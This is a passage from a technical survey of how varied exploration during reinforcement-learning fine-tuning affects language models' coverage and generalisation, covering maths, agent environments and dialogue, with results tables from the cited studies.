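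The paper reports pass@k only on the training tasks. GRPO raised single-attempt success towards the starting model's ceiling, while SGE solved tasks beyond that ceiling in all four environments. These results show that training with SGE found solutions that repeated sampling had not, but they don't measure coverage on new tasks.

Some of the benefit may come from information rather than variety. With SGE, the model can receive a failed program's error messages when it tries again, which ordinary GRPO doesn't allow. On 144 coding problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 256 attempts, learning from failed strategies mattered more than learning from successful ones. Using a single temperature throughout also lowered performance. SGE hardly helped a 600-million-parameter model, which could not plan well enough to use different strategies. Even for larger models, writing a strategy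 before each step makes the trained agent slower.

#### Learning without the instruction

In instruction-conditioned exploration, the trainer adds a strategy to the prompt as an instruction, such as "work backwards from the goal". This can make a response far more likely. Users won't add the instruction, so the model has to learn to produce the response without it.

The direct way is to add the instruction i to the prompt x, sample a response y, grade it, and then remove i before the update. The update then follows A · ∇ log π(y | x) instead of A · ∇ log π(y | x, i), so a correct y becomes more likely for the original prompt.

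To be unbiased, the update must also be multiplied by π(y | x) / π(y | x, i), because the sample came from a different distribution. If the instruction raises the probability of a solution from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10, this factor is 0.001, so each success has almost no effect on the model. Leaving the factor out lets the model learn quickly, but the training resembles imitation of successful examples, and the model moves further from what it would have done on its own.

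A trainer can instead leave the instruction in place and rely on the shared parameters to transfer what the model learns to prompts without it. SGE does this with its reminders of earlier strategies. They appear only in some training attempts and never in the tests, so the gains in the table above did not depend on having them at test time, although the agents still wrote their own strategies. RLAD, which also generates a strategy first, sometimes removes the strategy during training so that the model also practises without it. RLAD trained slowly in the coding environment and did worse there than plain GRPO.

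### What each method counts as new

Suppose the model usually solves the earlier problem of adding the numbers from 1 to 100 by pairing them, and gets 5,050. The table shows how four measures would probably treat other responses.

| Other response | Rarely written by the reference model (XPO, GEB) | New final answer | New hidden state | New strategy (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pairing in unusual words | Yes | No | Somewhat | No |
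| Formula n(n+1)/2, answer 5,050 | Only if the model seldom uses it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pairing with a slip, answer 5,150 | Somewhat | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Incoherent text ending in a number | Yes | Yes, if the number is new | Yes | Depends on the judge |

Counting answers rewards the slip but not the formula, which is the only useful alternative in the table. Counting suits problems where the model doesn't yet know the answer, but it is a poor way to preserve several methods for problems the model can already solve. Rare wording satisfies XPO's extra term, so XPO relies on the preference data to reject responses that are merely odd. Hidden states vary with both wording and method, and the reward calculated from them doesn't separate the two.

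A judge comes closest to capturing the intended meaning of strategy, but the policy can learn to fool it. For example, the judge might classify a response as new if it announces an unusual method and then pairs the numbers as before. SGE rewards only completing the task, so the announcement alone would receive no reward. It would still use up one of the group's attempts, and if all the strategies differ only in wording, SGE explores no more widely than ordinary sampling.

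## Tests on unseen problems, datasets and environments

Researchers test generalisation on problems held out from the training dataset, on other datasets of the same kind, in other environments and in other subjects. A method that does well on held-out problems may still fail in another subject. The studies also made different changes to training, any of which could improve the results. Some had the model try more varied actions, some gave it more varied tasks, and some trained it for longer or on more samples.

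### Unseen problems of the same kind

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared published reward-trained models with the models they started from, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the starting models overtook them on every mathematics test after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 problems, including all 19 that its trained version solved. Results were similar for programming problems and for mathematics problems with images.

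More attempts also mean more lucky guesses, so the researchers read the reasoning behind right answers to the 25 hardest grade-school problems that each model had solved. The starting model gave at least one sound solution to 24 of its problems, and the trained model to 23. The researchers also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the starting model's. Its coverage improved slightly but stayed lower than the starting model's, so low randomness at test time doesn't fully explain the loss.

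Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection. They tested it on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, which they call out-of-domain although it also consists of competition mathematics.

| Training step | Training problems (pass@1, pass@256) | Unseen Omni-MATH problems | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9, 67.2 | 10.2, 69.1 | 34.5, 96.2 |
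| 150 | 26.1, 66.3 | 25.1, 68.3 | 74.4, 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6, 65.3 | 27.1, 66.6 | 75.4, 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5, 64.3 | 28.3, 63.9 | 76.3, 95.4 |

Almost everything the model gained in the first 150 steps carried over to unseen problems. The next 300 steps added 16 points to pass@1 on the training problems but only 3 on the unseen Omni-MATH problems, and coverage on those unseen problems fell by more than 4 points. At 128 problems per step, 450 steps make 29 passes through the training set, so the later steps look like overtraining.

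At step 150, coverage had hardly changed. Three of the six algorithms studied, including PPO, matched or slightly exceeded the starting model's pass@256 on the unseen Omni-MATH problems. The conclusion that reward training can't go beyond the starting model therefore rests mainly on the published models and the later steps of this run.

The run also had little chance of finding solutions that the starting model would miss. It made about 230 attempts at each training problem (eight responses on each of 29 passes), fewer than the 256 attempts in the test. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 raised pass@128 slightly, but the starting model still overtook the trained one. The larger groups also quadrupled the number of responses per step, so the gain could have come from either wider sampling or more compute.

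### Why other studies find wider coverage

ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reward training, reports that coverage grew, most where the starting model was weak. Training length alone can't explain the disagreement, because longer training reduced coverage in the Omni-MATH run. Cheng and colleagues argue that the outcome depends on the starting model, the test and the training data. In their experiments, the same Qwen model's coverage on a programming test moved one way after training on mathematics alone and the other way after training on mathematics plus code.

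They also prove when each outcome must occur in their two-stage model, which first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that training removes every valid strategy on a share α of the test problems, and that the starting model's chance of picking a valid strategy exceeds ln(4/α)/N per attempt on all but at most α/4 of the problems, where N is the number of attempts. The starting model's coverage is then higher than the trained model's by more than α/2. For example, if α is 10% and N is 1,024, a starting model with a chance above 0.36% per attempt on at least 97.5% of the problems solves over 5 percentage points more of them than the trained model. The trained model can have higher coverage when the starting model's chance is below 1/(4N), or about 0.02% in this example, on many problems and training makes the rare valid strategy common.

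Reward training widened coverage in *AuXSpec* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs, first by imitation and then by reward. Within 256 attempts, the reward-trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems and the imitation-trained model solved 85.7%. The reward-trained model solved more than that in only 8 attempts. It solved 33 problems that the imitation-trained model did not, and failed on one that the imitation-trained model solved. *KARL* (2026), which trained an agent to search for information, found that the best of two attempts after training scored higher than the best of 16 before. But 16 attempts are few, and in mathematics the starting models often needed many more to catch up with the trained ones.

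A model still has to produce rare successes during training to learn from them. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by changing the starting model's probabilities before reward training. In one task, a model that had first learned the correct derivation by imitation soon reached about 85% accuracy, while an unmodified model stalled near 10% because it hardly ever sampled the complete derivation.

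These results are compatible because reward training can widen coverage most on problems that the starting model solves too rarely to succeed reliably in the test, but often enough to succeed during training. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts, so training could raise coverage only slightly but could lower it considerably.

### Higher coverage is not transfer

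A model can gain coverage without gaining transfer, the ability to do well when the problems change. If training raises the chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 0.1% to 1%, pass@256, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts succeeds, rises from 23% to 92%, but someone who asks once will hardly notice. Many attempts also help only if something can pick out the right answer. A program can do this for mathematics or code, but often not for advice about a lease.

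Coverage can rise without the model learning which answers are right. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) fine-tuned a model for coverage without a reward or check of correctness. On DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, the share solved within 100 attempts rose from 50.7% to 63.2%, but single-attempt accuracy fell from 35.7% to 29.3%. Across DS-1000 and two other tests, the fine-tuned model solved 244 of the 600 problems that the starting model had failed in all 200 attempts. It probably did so by spreading its attempts over more of the programs it could already write.

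*Composition-RL* (2026), which builds new training problems by combining existing ones, reports separate averages for mathematics and for tests in other subjects. The average for other subjects combines pass@8 on the science test GPQA with pass@1 on MMLU-Pro, so it mixes coverage with single-attempt accuracy. The method changes the training problems rather than how the model samples its answers.

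### Different reasoning or different wording

A fall in coverage doesn't show what kind of variety the model lost. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examined this using about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems. A language model split each solution into steps and merged steps with the same meaning, producing a tree for each problem. The tree branches where solutions continue in different ways.

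At each branch, they measured how strongly a model preferred one of two continuations. They averaged each continuation's log-probability per token, converted the two averages into probabilities that sum to one, and calculated the entropy. For example, averages of −0.2 and −0.4 give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 and an entropy of 0.69. With averages of −0.1 and −0.8, the preference is stronger, so the entropy falls to 0.64.

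In all four model families, the reward-trained model had stronger preferences between steps with different meanings than the distilled model, which had learned by imitating a stronger model's solutions. In three of the four, this gap was larger than the gap for steps that differed only in wording, although in one of those three the result could be due to chance. When models wrote 128 continuations of their own from each of 200 shared starting points, reward training reduced the average number of distinct continuations by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Gemma 3.

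Testing on mazes doesn't require a judge of meaning. The researchers taught Qwen3-8B to solve mazes by imitation, then trained it further with rewards, and tested both versions on 500 mazes.

| Rule for choosing moves | Solved before reward training | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.6% | 13.0% |
| Moves into walls blocked | 62.6% | 39.2% |
| Next step on the shortest route blocked | 3.8% | 4.6% |

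The reward-trained model did better when moves were unrestricted. But when the program blocked every move into a wall, the earlier model did far better because it tried more of the valid routes. Reward training had taught the model to avoid illegal moves but had also reduced its exploration of legal ones.

Reward training made the maze model better at recovering from mistakes. In dead ends, its average probability of turning back rose from 0.7% to 15.4%. Given a mathematics solution with an irrelevant step inserted, reward-trained models still reached the right answer 4 to 29 percentage points more often than distilled ones. A model can therefore become more reliable on unseen problems of a familiar kind while considering fewer real alternatives. Both versions in the maze test share the same starting point, so the comparison isolates the effect of adding reward training. It doesn't test whether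 wider exploration during that training would have kept more routes.

### Other datasets of the same kind

Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning*, come close to changing only how varied the model's actions are. Their method (EDO) adds a term to the training loss that is proportional to

average of [ log π(y | x) − log π_prev(y | x) ] over responses y from the previous policy

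This works like XPO's exploration term, except that it pushes the policy away from its own previous version instead of from a fixed reference model. EDO needs no extra prompts, and a KL penalty still keeps the policy near the reference model.

Two models trained on 1,000 difficult competition questions were tested on five other mathematics datasets. The table shows their average accuracy with a single answer and with a majority vote over ten answers. ETO trains a model repeatedly on pairs of right and wrong responses.

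| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B, one answer | Qwen2.5-7B, vote | Llama-3.1-8B, one answer | Llama-3.1-8B, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 36.5 | 44.3 | 18.2 | 24.7 |
| Pairs with EDO | 37.6 | 45.0 | 20.0 | 25.8 |
| GRPO | 37.8 | 43.4 | 17.9 | 23.1 |
| GRPO with EDO | 40.5 | 45.8 | 20.6 | 25.5 |

The reported average gains range from 0.8 to 2.4 points, but they depend heavily on a few questions because the average gives each 30-question AIME set as much weight as the 500 questions of MATH500. With voting, adding EDO to GRPO improved Qwen's results by the equivalent of one question on each of the two AIME sets, which accounts for more than half of its average gain. Llama's gain of two questions on AIME 2025 also accounts for more than half of its average gain.

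EDO's gain over GRPO was at least as large with one answer as with a vote, so EDO did more than widen the choice of answers to vote on. On unseen questions from the same sources as the training set, its single-answer accuracy was 3.5 points higher than GRPO's for Qwen and 2.1 points higher for Llama. On the five other sets, it was 2.7 points higher for both models. It is not clear from this that EDO improved transfer. As with EDE on the game Bigfish, the model may have learned more in training and kept that advantage elsewhere.

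### Exploration that creates new tasks

In ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, agents can visit places and use objects that their tasks never call for. *STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to create training tasks. A program takes random valid actions and records what it observes. It discards error messages, limits repeats, and keeps only observations that it can reach again in three replays. The language model must then reach one of these observations from the same starting point, and it receives a reward of 1 if the text matches. After 80 steps of this training with GRPO, the model trains on ordinary tasks written by people.

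With Qwen3-4B, the extra stage raised average success from 86.1% to 92.0% in ALFWorld and from 49.6% to 55.5% in ScienceWorld, but the model given this stage also trained for 80 more steps. To control for the extra training in a test of transfer, the researchers trained one copy of the model on State2State tasks in ScienceWorld and another on human-written ScienceWorld tasks for the same number of steps, then trained both on ALFWorld.

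| First stage, in ScienceWorld | ALFWorld, familiar scenes | ALFWorld, unfamiliar scenes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% | 85.8% | 86.1% |
| Human-written tasks | 86.4% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| State2State tasks | 88.6% | 90.3% | 89.4% |

More steps alone therefore don't explain the result, but the evidence is weak. The gap between the two kinds of first stage is about seven of 274 test tasks, and the researchers report one result for each. The final stage also took place in ALFWorld, so the test measures whether ScienceWorld training prepares a model to learn in ALFWorld, not whether the model could succeed there without practice.

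Lei and colleagues also compared two explorers within ScienceWorld. Success after both stages was 55.5% when random actions supplied the target observations and 52.6% when a stronger language model explored instead. The researchers suspect that the language model kept to places that resemble human tasks. Only the explorer changed, and the trained model learned only from the tasks that the explorer's actions produced, so more varied actions helped by making the tasks more varied.

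### Learning to explore

A model can also learn to explore while solving a task. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten groups of tasks that require gathering information, such as twenty questions, Battleship and a murder mystery. For most tasks, its method, Paprika, samples 20 attempts at a high temperature of 1.5 and filters out unlikely tokens. It then trains the model to imitate successful attempts and to prefer them to failed or slower ones.

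To test transfer, they left one group of tasks out of training at a time. Training on only the other nine groups raised the model's success rate from 42% to 62% on a bandit task, in which it has 20 tries to find the best of several levers. Results improved on most of the omitted groups shown in the study, but hardly at all on the code-breaking game Mastermind. These tests are more demanding than the State2State test because they use new kinds of task and allow no further training.

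The researchers also trained the same model on 100,000 ordinary conversations between people and GPT-4. It got worse at every group of tasks, so the benefit of Paprika didn't come simply from seeing more multi-turn exchanges. But this control changes more than the type of task, because the conversations came from another model, while Paprika used the model's own attempts. The transfer test has no version with varied tasks and a low temperature, or with one group of tasks and a high temperature, so Paprika's result supports combining varied tasks with varied attempts, but not either one alone.

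*Connect the Dots* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) rewards exploration that helps in later tasks. In its version of a game about crossing a frozen lake, four buttons move the player in directions that change with each environment. After every task, the model can write notes for the next one. On the first task, where having to guess what the buttons do limits any player, training raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from about 18% to 45%. On the fourth task, it rose from 28% to 76% because the model could use its notes. The reward covers future tasks as well as the current one, so the improvement can't be attributed to more varied sampling.

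Ye and colleagues reward exploration more directly. In some training episodes the agent has no task, and its reward is the fraction of listed places, objects and possible actions that it discovers. To compare how well different models explore, they give each model's notes to the same Qwen3-4B agent, which then attempts the tasks. This separates the value of the information from the skill of the agent that uses it.

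### More varied tasks with the same amount of data

In *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025) changed the mixture of training tasks while keeping the amount of data and the training settings the same. In ALFWorld, they trained one agent only to pick up objects and put them somewhere. They trained a second on four other types of task, such as heating and cooling objects, and a third on all six types.

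| Training tasks | Success at picking and placing | Success on all types |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing only | 63% | 59% |
| Four other types | 82% | 80% |
| All six types | 76% | 74% |

The second agent beat the specialist by 19 percentage points at the specialist's own task. One likely reason is that heating an object also involves finding it, picking it up and putting it somewhere, so the other tasks may have given more practice at those skills. The third agent did worse than the second although its tasks were more varied, which suggests that the choice of tasks matters as well as their number.

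Variety also helped in a similar test on software problems, where training on five code projects instead of one raised the score on that one project from 28% to 37%. But in TextWorld, a text adventure game, training on a mix of two kinds of game worked less well than training on the better kind alone. An agent trained in games with eight rooms and three objects succeeded in 51% of games with eight rooms and twelve objects, as often as an agent trained directly on those larger games. An agent trained in games with two rooms and twelve objects succeeded in 27%. When the same number of training episodes was split equally between the two kinds, the agent succeeded in 34%.

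All these agents sampled their actions at the same temperature, so the differences come from the tasks. Task variety can therefore have a large effect without any change in the exploration method, and researchers need to hold task variety constant before they attribute a gain to varied actions.

### Learning from one's own attempts or from examples

Researchers often cite Chu and colleagues (2025) and Huan and colleagues (2025) as evidence that reward training generalises better than imitation to unfamiliar tasks. One possible reason is that a model trained by reward tries many responses, while a model trained by imitation sees one. But the two methods also differ in several other ways, including who wrote the responses and whether the model learns from wrong answers.

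Cheng and colleagues ran their own comparison of imitation and reward training using Huan and colleagues' mathematics data, and imitation caused much more forgetting. Reward training sampled 16 responses to each of 512 problems at each of 200 steps, or about 1.6 million responses in total, while imitation used 60,000 examples, counting repeats. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the Qwen model trained by imitation did better than the versions trained by reward.

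Training on examples can also teach a model strategies that it would rarely find by itself. Yue and colleagues found that distilling DeepSeek-R1 into a model raised its coverage at every number of attempts, whereas training the same starting model with rewards lowered its coverage when many attempts were allowed. The distilled model differed from the reward-trained one both in its training method and in having DeepSeek-R1's solutions to learn from.

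Wang and Ammanabrolu trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on small TextWorld games and tested it on similar games and on harder ones with more rooms, more objects and longer solutions. They gave each training method the same budget, counting one demonstration as ten episodes of reward training.

| Demonstrations | Reward episodes | Similar games | Harder games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 54% | 11% |
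| 60 | 400 | 85% | 59% |
| 80 | 200 | 95% | 35% |
| 100 | 0 | 95% | 55% |

Imitation alone transferred far better than reward training alone. Even 5,000 reward episodes, five times the budget, gave only 12% on the harder games. The starting model solved 1% of those games, so it probably lacked skills that the demonstrations supplied. Combining 60 demonstrations with 400 episodes did best, but beat imitation alone by only four points. Results also changed erratically with the number of demonstrations. Without reward training, 60 demonstrations gave 53% on the harder games, but 80 gave 29%.

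Trying many responses therefore doesn't by itself make reward training generalise better than imitation. A fair test of variety would compare training the model to imitate one of its own correct solutions per problem with training it to imitate several different ones, using the same number of examples.

### Which comparisons isolate varied actions

| Comparison | What changed | Does it separate varied actions from other causes? |
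|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues, 8 or 32 responses per problem | Number of samples | No, compute per step rose fourfold |
| Li and colleagues, GRPO with or without EDO | Exploration term | Mostly, with the same prompts and algorithm |
| Lei and colleagues, random or language-model explorer | Explorer's actions | No, the actions affected training only by creating tasks |
| Tajwar and colleagues, before and after Paprika | Tasks, sampling and training | No |
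| Wang and Ammanabrolu, one or several types of task | Tasks | No, it isolates the choice of tasks |
| Cheng and colleagues, reward or imitation | Source of responses, feedback and compute | No |

EDO is the clearest case in the table, but it was tested only on mathematics. The household experiment by Dupty and colleagues also comes close to isolating the effect of varied actions, because it penalised repeated observations and kept all other settings the same. Its tests covered only unfamiliar rooms in the same simulator. Strategy-Guided Exploration gave larger gains on unseen tasks, but it also let the model learn from earlier attempts.

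An experiment could separate the effects of wide sampling and varied tasks by training four versions of a model, with narrow or wide sampling on few or many kinds of task, and the same number of responses for each. Testing all four on a subject absent from their training would show whether wide sampling helps there and whether it can replace varied tasks. The researchers would also need to record which problems gave a learning signal, because wider sampling can produce the first right answer to a problem the model had always failed. The model then starts learning from that problem under GRPO, so it is in effect training on more varied tasks even though the prompts haven't changed.

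## Conversation: new topics, new users and longer dialogues

In conversation, a change of domain can mean a new topic, a new type of user, a longer dialogue or a new kind of request. For an assistant trained to answer adults' billing questions, a question about a lease is a new topic and a child is a new type of user. Someone who wants comfort instead of a solution is making a new kind of request.

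In conversation, an action is one turn by the assistant. The most important feature of a turn is its function, which can be to answer, ask for a missing detail, check what the user meant, decline or offer comfort.

### An assistant that never needed to ask

Suppose a company trains a support assistant on short requests that already contain every detail. The assistant can answer at once or ask a question first. Either way it solves 90% of the problems, but each extra turn multiplies the reward by 0.9. The average reward is 0.90 for answering at once and 0.81 for asking first. Training teaches the assistant to answer at once, and trying more questions would only confirm that asking lowers the reward.

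The assistant then meets users who begin with "it doesn't work" and reveal the details over several turns. If four causes are equally likely and the conversation ends after the first proposed fix, answering at once earns an average of a quarter of 0.90, or about 0.23, while asking first still earns 0.81. The same failure occurs when training removes a strategy that is useful only on other tasks.

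Adding vague requests to the training data changes which policy is best:

| Share of vague requests in training | Always answer | Always ask | Ask only when the request is vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

If the training data includes any vague requests, the best policy asks a clarifying question only when it needs to. To learn this, the model must sometimes respond to vague requests with a question during training. If it rarely does, most groups of sampled responses won't contain a question to reinforce. Varied tasks make asking worthwhile, and wider sampling makes the model more likely to try it. The reward must also cover the rest of the conversation.

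### Training on problems that arrive in pieces

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained models on problems split into pieces, with one piece given per turn. Models of the time did badly at this. GPT-4.1 solved 86.5% of database tasks when all the pieces came in one message, but only 46.0% when they came one at a time. Such models tend to answer too early and then build on their own wrong guesses.

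The training used GRPO on whole conversations, so the model's earlier replies became part of its input. In 90% of the conversations, the model received every piece of the problem and got a reward for a correct final answer. The other 10% stopped early, and the model got a reward only for writing "Abstain". The number of pieces per conversation rose from two to five during training, increasing only when the average reward reached 80% of its level on complete problems.

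The training data contained only mathematics and programming, but the tests included two other kinds of task. The table shows accuracy when the model receives the problem in pieces.

| Task | In training? | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 72.8 → 82.2 | 59.8 → 79.2 |
| Programming | Yes | 35.0 → 44.8 | 31.0 → 41.2 |
| Database queries | No | 46.1 → 63.2 | 38.5 → 65.4 |
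| Calls to software tools | No | 48.5 → 52.3 | 35.0 → 49.3 |

The benefit carried over to new kinds of request, although a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained only one or two points on the two untrained tasks. But the conversations still followed the same pattern, in which the next piece of information arrives whatever the model writes. The model can therefore learn to wait for information, but not which question to ask.

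The mix of training conversations strongly affected the smallest model in experiments. Before training, it kept 59% of its single-message accuracy when problems came in pieces, and it recognised 23% of incomplete problems. Training without any incomplete problems raised the share of accuracy kept to 64% but lowered recognition to 17%. With 10% incomplete problems in training, the model kept 72% of its accuracy and recognised 68% of incomplete problems. With 50%, it recognised 93% of them but kept only 27% of its accuracy, because it had learned to abstain on almost every problem.

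Starting with short conversations also helped, as the model kept 72% of its accuracy with that schedule and 63% without it. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to early training, when the model rarely reaches a correct answer at the end of a long conversation and so has little to learn from. A schedule can partly compensate when sampling fails to find correct answers.

### Better on new inputs, less varied in output

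*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) is an older paper often cited on how variety relates to generalisation. It compared three ways of adapting LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. The first was SFT. The second was RLHF, which trained the SFT model further using PPO and a KL penalty. The third, best-of-16, sampled 16 responses from the SFT model and used the reward model to pick one. GPT-4 then judged how often each method's output beat a reference answer.

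| Training data | Shifted test | Better score | Smaller drop from familiar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries | News articles to summarise | RLHF | Neither |
| Generated instructions | AlpacaEval, instructions from several public datasets | RLHF | Neither |
| Generated instructions | Sequential Instructions, with several steps in one prompt | RLHF | RLHF, by a wide margin |

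RLHF beat SFT on all three shifted tests, but it also beat SFT on familiar inputs. Sequential Instructions was the only test where RLHF's performance clearly dropped less than SFT's when the inputs changed. In direct comparisons of the two models' answers, RLHF's win rate over SFT was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on familiar instructions, which suggests a small advantage there as well.

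The researchers measured output variety by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs at a temperature of 1. RLHF's summaries of the same text were much more alike than SFT's, in both word sequences and meaning (measured with sentence embeddings). A third measure, which counts contradictions between outputs, showed no meaningful difference. RLHF also made summaries of different texts slightly more alike. A stronger KL penalty, which should have kept the model closer to SFT, lowered both the scores and the variety.

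These results count against treating varied outputs as a sign of good generalisation. The model with less varied summaries wrote better ones for news articles, a type of text it had not trained on. A model can handle a new input well by giving the same good response every time, and 16 different summaries can all be poor.

Kirk and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that generalisation requires a loss of variety, because the loss and the clearest gain in generalisation appeared in different tasks. They found the loss only in summarisation, where neither method had a smaller drop on new inputs. On instructions, where RLHF's advantage in generalisation was clearest, they found no meaningful difference in variety, though they suspect that their measures don't suit long answers.

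The experiment also doesn't show whether varied sampling during training helps, because it measured the outputs of finished models and never compared RLHF runs that explored to different degrees. RLHF and SFT differ in more than exploration, since only RLHF learns from human preferences. Best-of-16 shows the effect of using those preferences only to choose among outputs, without further training the model that writes them. It beat RLHF on summaries but did worse on instructions. The reward model was still useful on news summaries, where it agreed with human choices 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts.

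### Varying what a reply does

Measures based on word sequences and sentence embeddings can also miss the kind of variety that matters in a dialogue. Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, sorted the sentences of emotional-support conversations into ten tactics, such as validating feelings, asking questions and giving advice. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeated a tactic in the next turn 50–56% of the time, compared with 27% for human supporters. A standard measure of similarity in meaning gave almost the same score for people and models.

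Reply length may explain much of this gap. In the test conversations, human replies averaged 21 words and two tactics, while replies from an untrained Qwen3-4B averaged 75 words and 4.7 tactics. If tactics were picked at random from the ten, a reply with 4.7 would repeat a given earlier tactic 47% of the time, and a reply with two would repeat it 20% of the time. The actual rates were 57% for Qwen and 27% for people, which are 10 and 7 points higher.

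The researchers' training method, MINT, adds a reward for changing tactics. It compares the mix of tactics in a reply, Q, with the mix in the supporter's previous turn, P:

novelty = Σ Q(k) · log( Q(k) / P(k) )

The sum runs over the ten tactics, and a small constant added to every count avoids division by zero. Suppose the previous turn had two sentences of validation and two of advice. A reply with the same mix has a novelty of 0. Replacing the advice with two questions gives 1.22, and replacing all four sentences with two questions and two paraphrases gives 2.44. GRPO trains the model on this score and a separate reward for the quality of the support.

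The table shows judged empathy on a scale of 1 to 5 and the share of tactics repeated from one turn to the next.

| Method | Empathy, 1.7B | Repetition, 1.7B | Empathy, 4B | Repetition, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 3.60 | 51% | 3.75 | 57% |
| Prompt listing the tactics used so far | 3.89 | 40% | 3.78 | 40% |
| Quality reward only | 4.42 | 65% | 4.62 | 67% |
| Quality reward and token-entropy bonus | 4.38 | 63% | 4.58 | 57% |
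| MINT | 4.54 | 51% | 4.67 | 42% |

Rewarding quality alone made both models more repetitive, and an entropy bonus on tokens only partly corrected this. MINT reduced repetition in the larger model without reducing the number of tactics per reply, so the model had learned to switch between tactics. In the smaller model, MINT only prevented the increase in repetition caused by rewarding quality alone. Listing the earlier tactics in the prompt reduced repetition at least as much as MINT did, without any training, but improved empathy only slightly.

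The results depend heavily on how the reward defines variety. When Zhan and colleagues rewarded using many tactics within a single reply, the 4-billion-parameter model used almost nine per reply. Repetition rose to 86%, and empathy fell to 3.49, below the untrained model's score. The empathy scores call for some caution, because the judge gave human replies only 2.90 and MINT's replies were more than twice as long as those of the untrained models.

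Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Spoken Dialogue Generation*, trained a tutor for schoolchildren learning English and rewarded it for varied wording. The tutor has to stay within the vocabulary for the child's level. Ordinary GRPO with a reward for staying within that vocabulary cut violations from 55% to 3%, but variety fell from 0.72 to 0.39 and judged quality fell from 4.23 to 3.84. Their method, DDPO, samples several conversations from the same opening. It penalises the tutor's first reply for resembling the first replies in the other conversations, and later replies for repeating words from the child's message or the tutor's previous turn.

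With these penalties and a learned quality score, variety stayed at 0.72, violations fell to 7% and quality rose to 4.34. The quality score alone had raised quality to 4.33, so the extra variety barely affected quality. Penalising similar first replies without the quality score produced more varied but worse dialogue, which the researchers suspect was partly incoherent.

Older dialogue systems offer a cleaner test of exploration because they choose from a list of acts, such as requesting a date or confirming a booking. In *An Efficient Task-Oriented Dialogue Policy*, Zhao, Niu and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to make these choices. Alongside an ordinary Q-learning agent, their method keeps a population of networks, combines the successful ones and randomly changes their weights. Each network follows its own policy through a conversation, so the search covers whole policies as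 well as single acts. When a network beats the best score so far, the method copies it into the population to speed up the search.

| Task (success after 500 rounds of training) | No random acts | 5% random acts | Population search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cinema tickets | 56% | 77% | 86% |
| Restaurant bookings | 57% | 58% | 79% |
| Taxi orders | 59% | 67% | 82% |

More exploration did not always help. Populations of more than three networks did worse than a population of three, and with a bonus for unfamiliar states, success was below 10% for restaurants and taxis. The population also held more conversations than the single agents, although the method stored only a share of them for training, to match the single agents. The researchers found similar advantages on MultiWOZ, a dataset covering seven domains such as hotels and trains, but they trained and tested on the same domains.

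### The missing user

Most training on conversations uses simulated users, which limits what a model can learn by exploring. A simulated user who patiently answers every question makes asking questions seem more effective than it would be with people who give up. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated pupils lack the unpredictability, emotions and varied mistakes of real children.

Using recorded conversations avoids the need for a simulator, but the model never has to deal with the effects of its own replies. Zhan and colleagues generate each reply from the original conversation up to that point, because the person's next message responds to what the original supporter wrote. They left live tests for later because asking distressed people to confide in an experimental system raises ethical concerns.

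Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose learning from conversations with real users between rounds of training. A company releases the current assistant, records how its conversations end and trains a model to predict the eventual reward from any reply:

Q(s, a) = expected discounted reward for the rest of the conversation after reply a in situation s

Ordinary single-turn GRPO can then use Q as its reward. In the support example, when a request is vague, Q would be 0.81 for asking a question and about 0.23 for answering immediately, so the question would get credit for the solution it makes possible.

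However, the predictions are reliable only for the kinds of reply in the recordings. If the released assistant never asks questions, there is no data for Q to learn what happens when it does. Jiang and colleagues suggest releasing a more exploratory version, for instance one told to vary its tone, length and use of emoji. They did not test this, and those changes would not make the assistant ask a question instead of answering.

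The method earned the highest reward on new scenarios in five of six negotiation games. The tests used another language model in place of real users. In a job-offer negotiation, the method scored 0.35, compared with 0.28 for GRPO that considered only the current turn. In the sixth game, about sharing camping supplies, it scored 0.45 and a competing method scored 0.54.

The dialogue studies differ in how far their tests move from the training domain.

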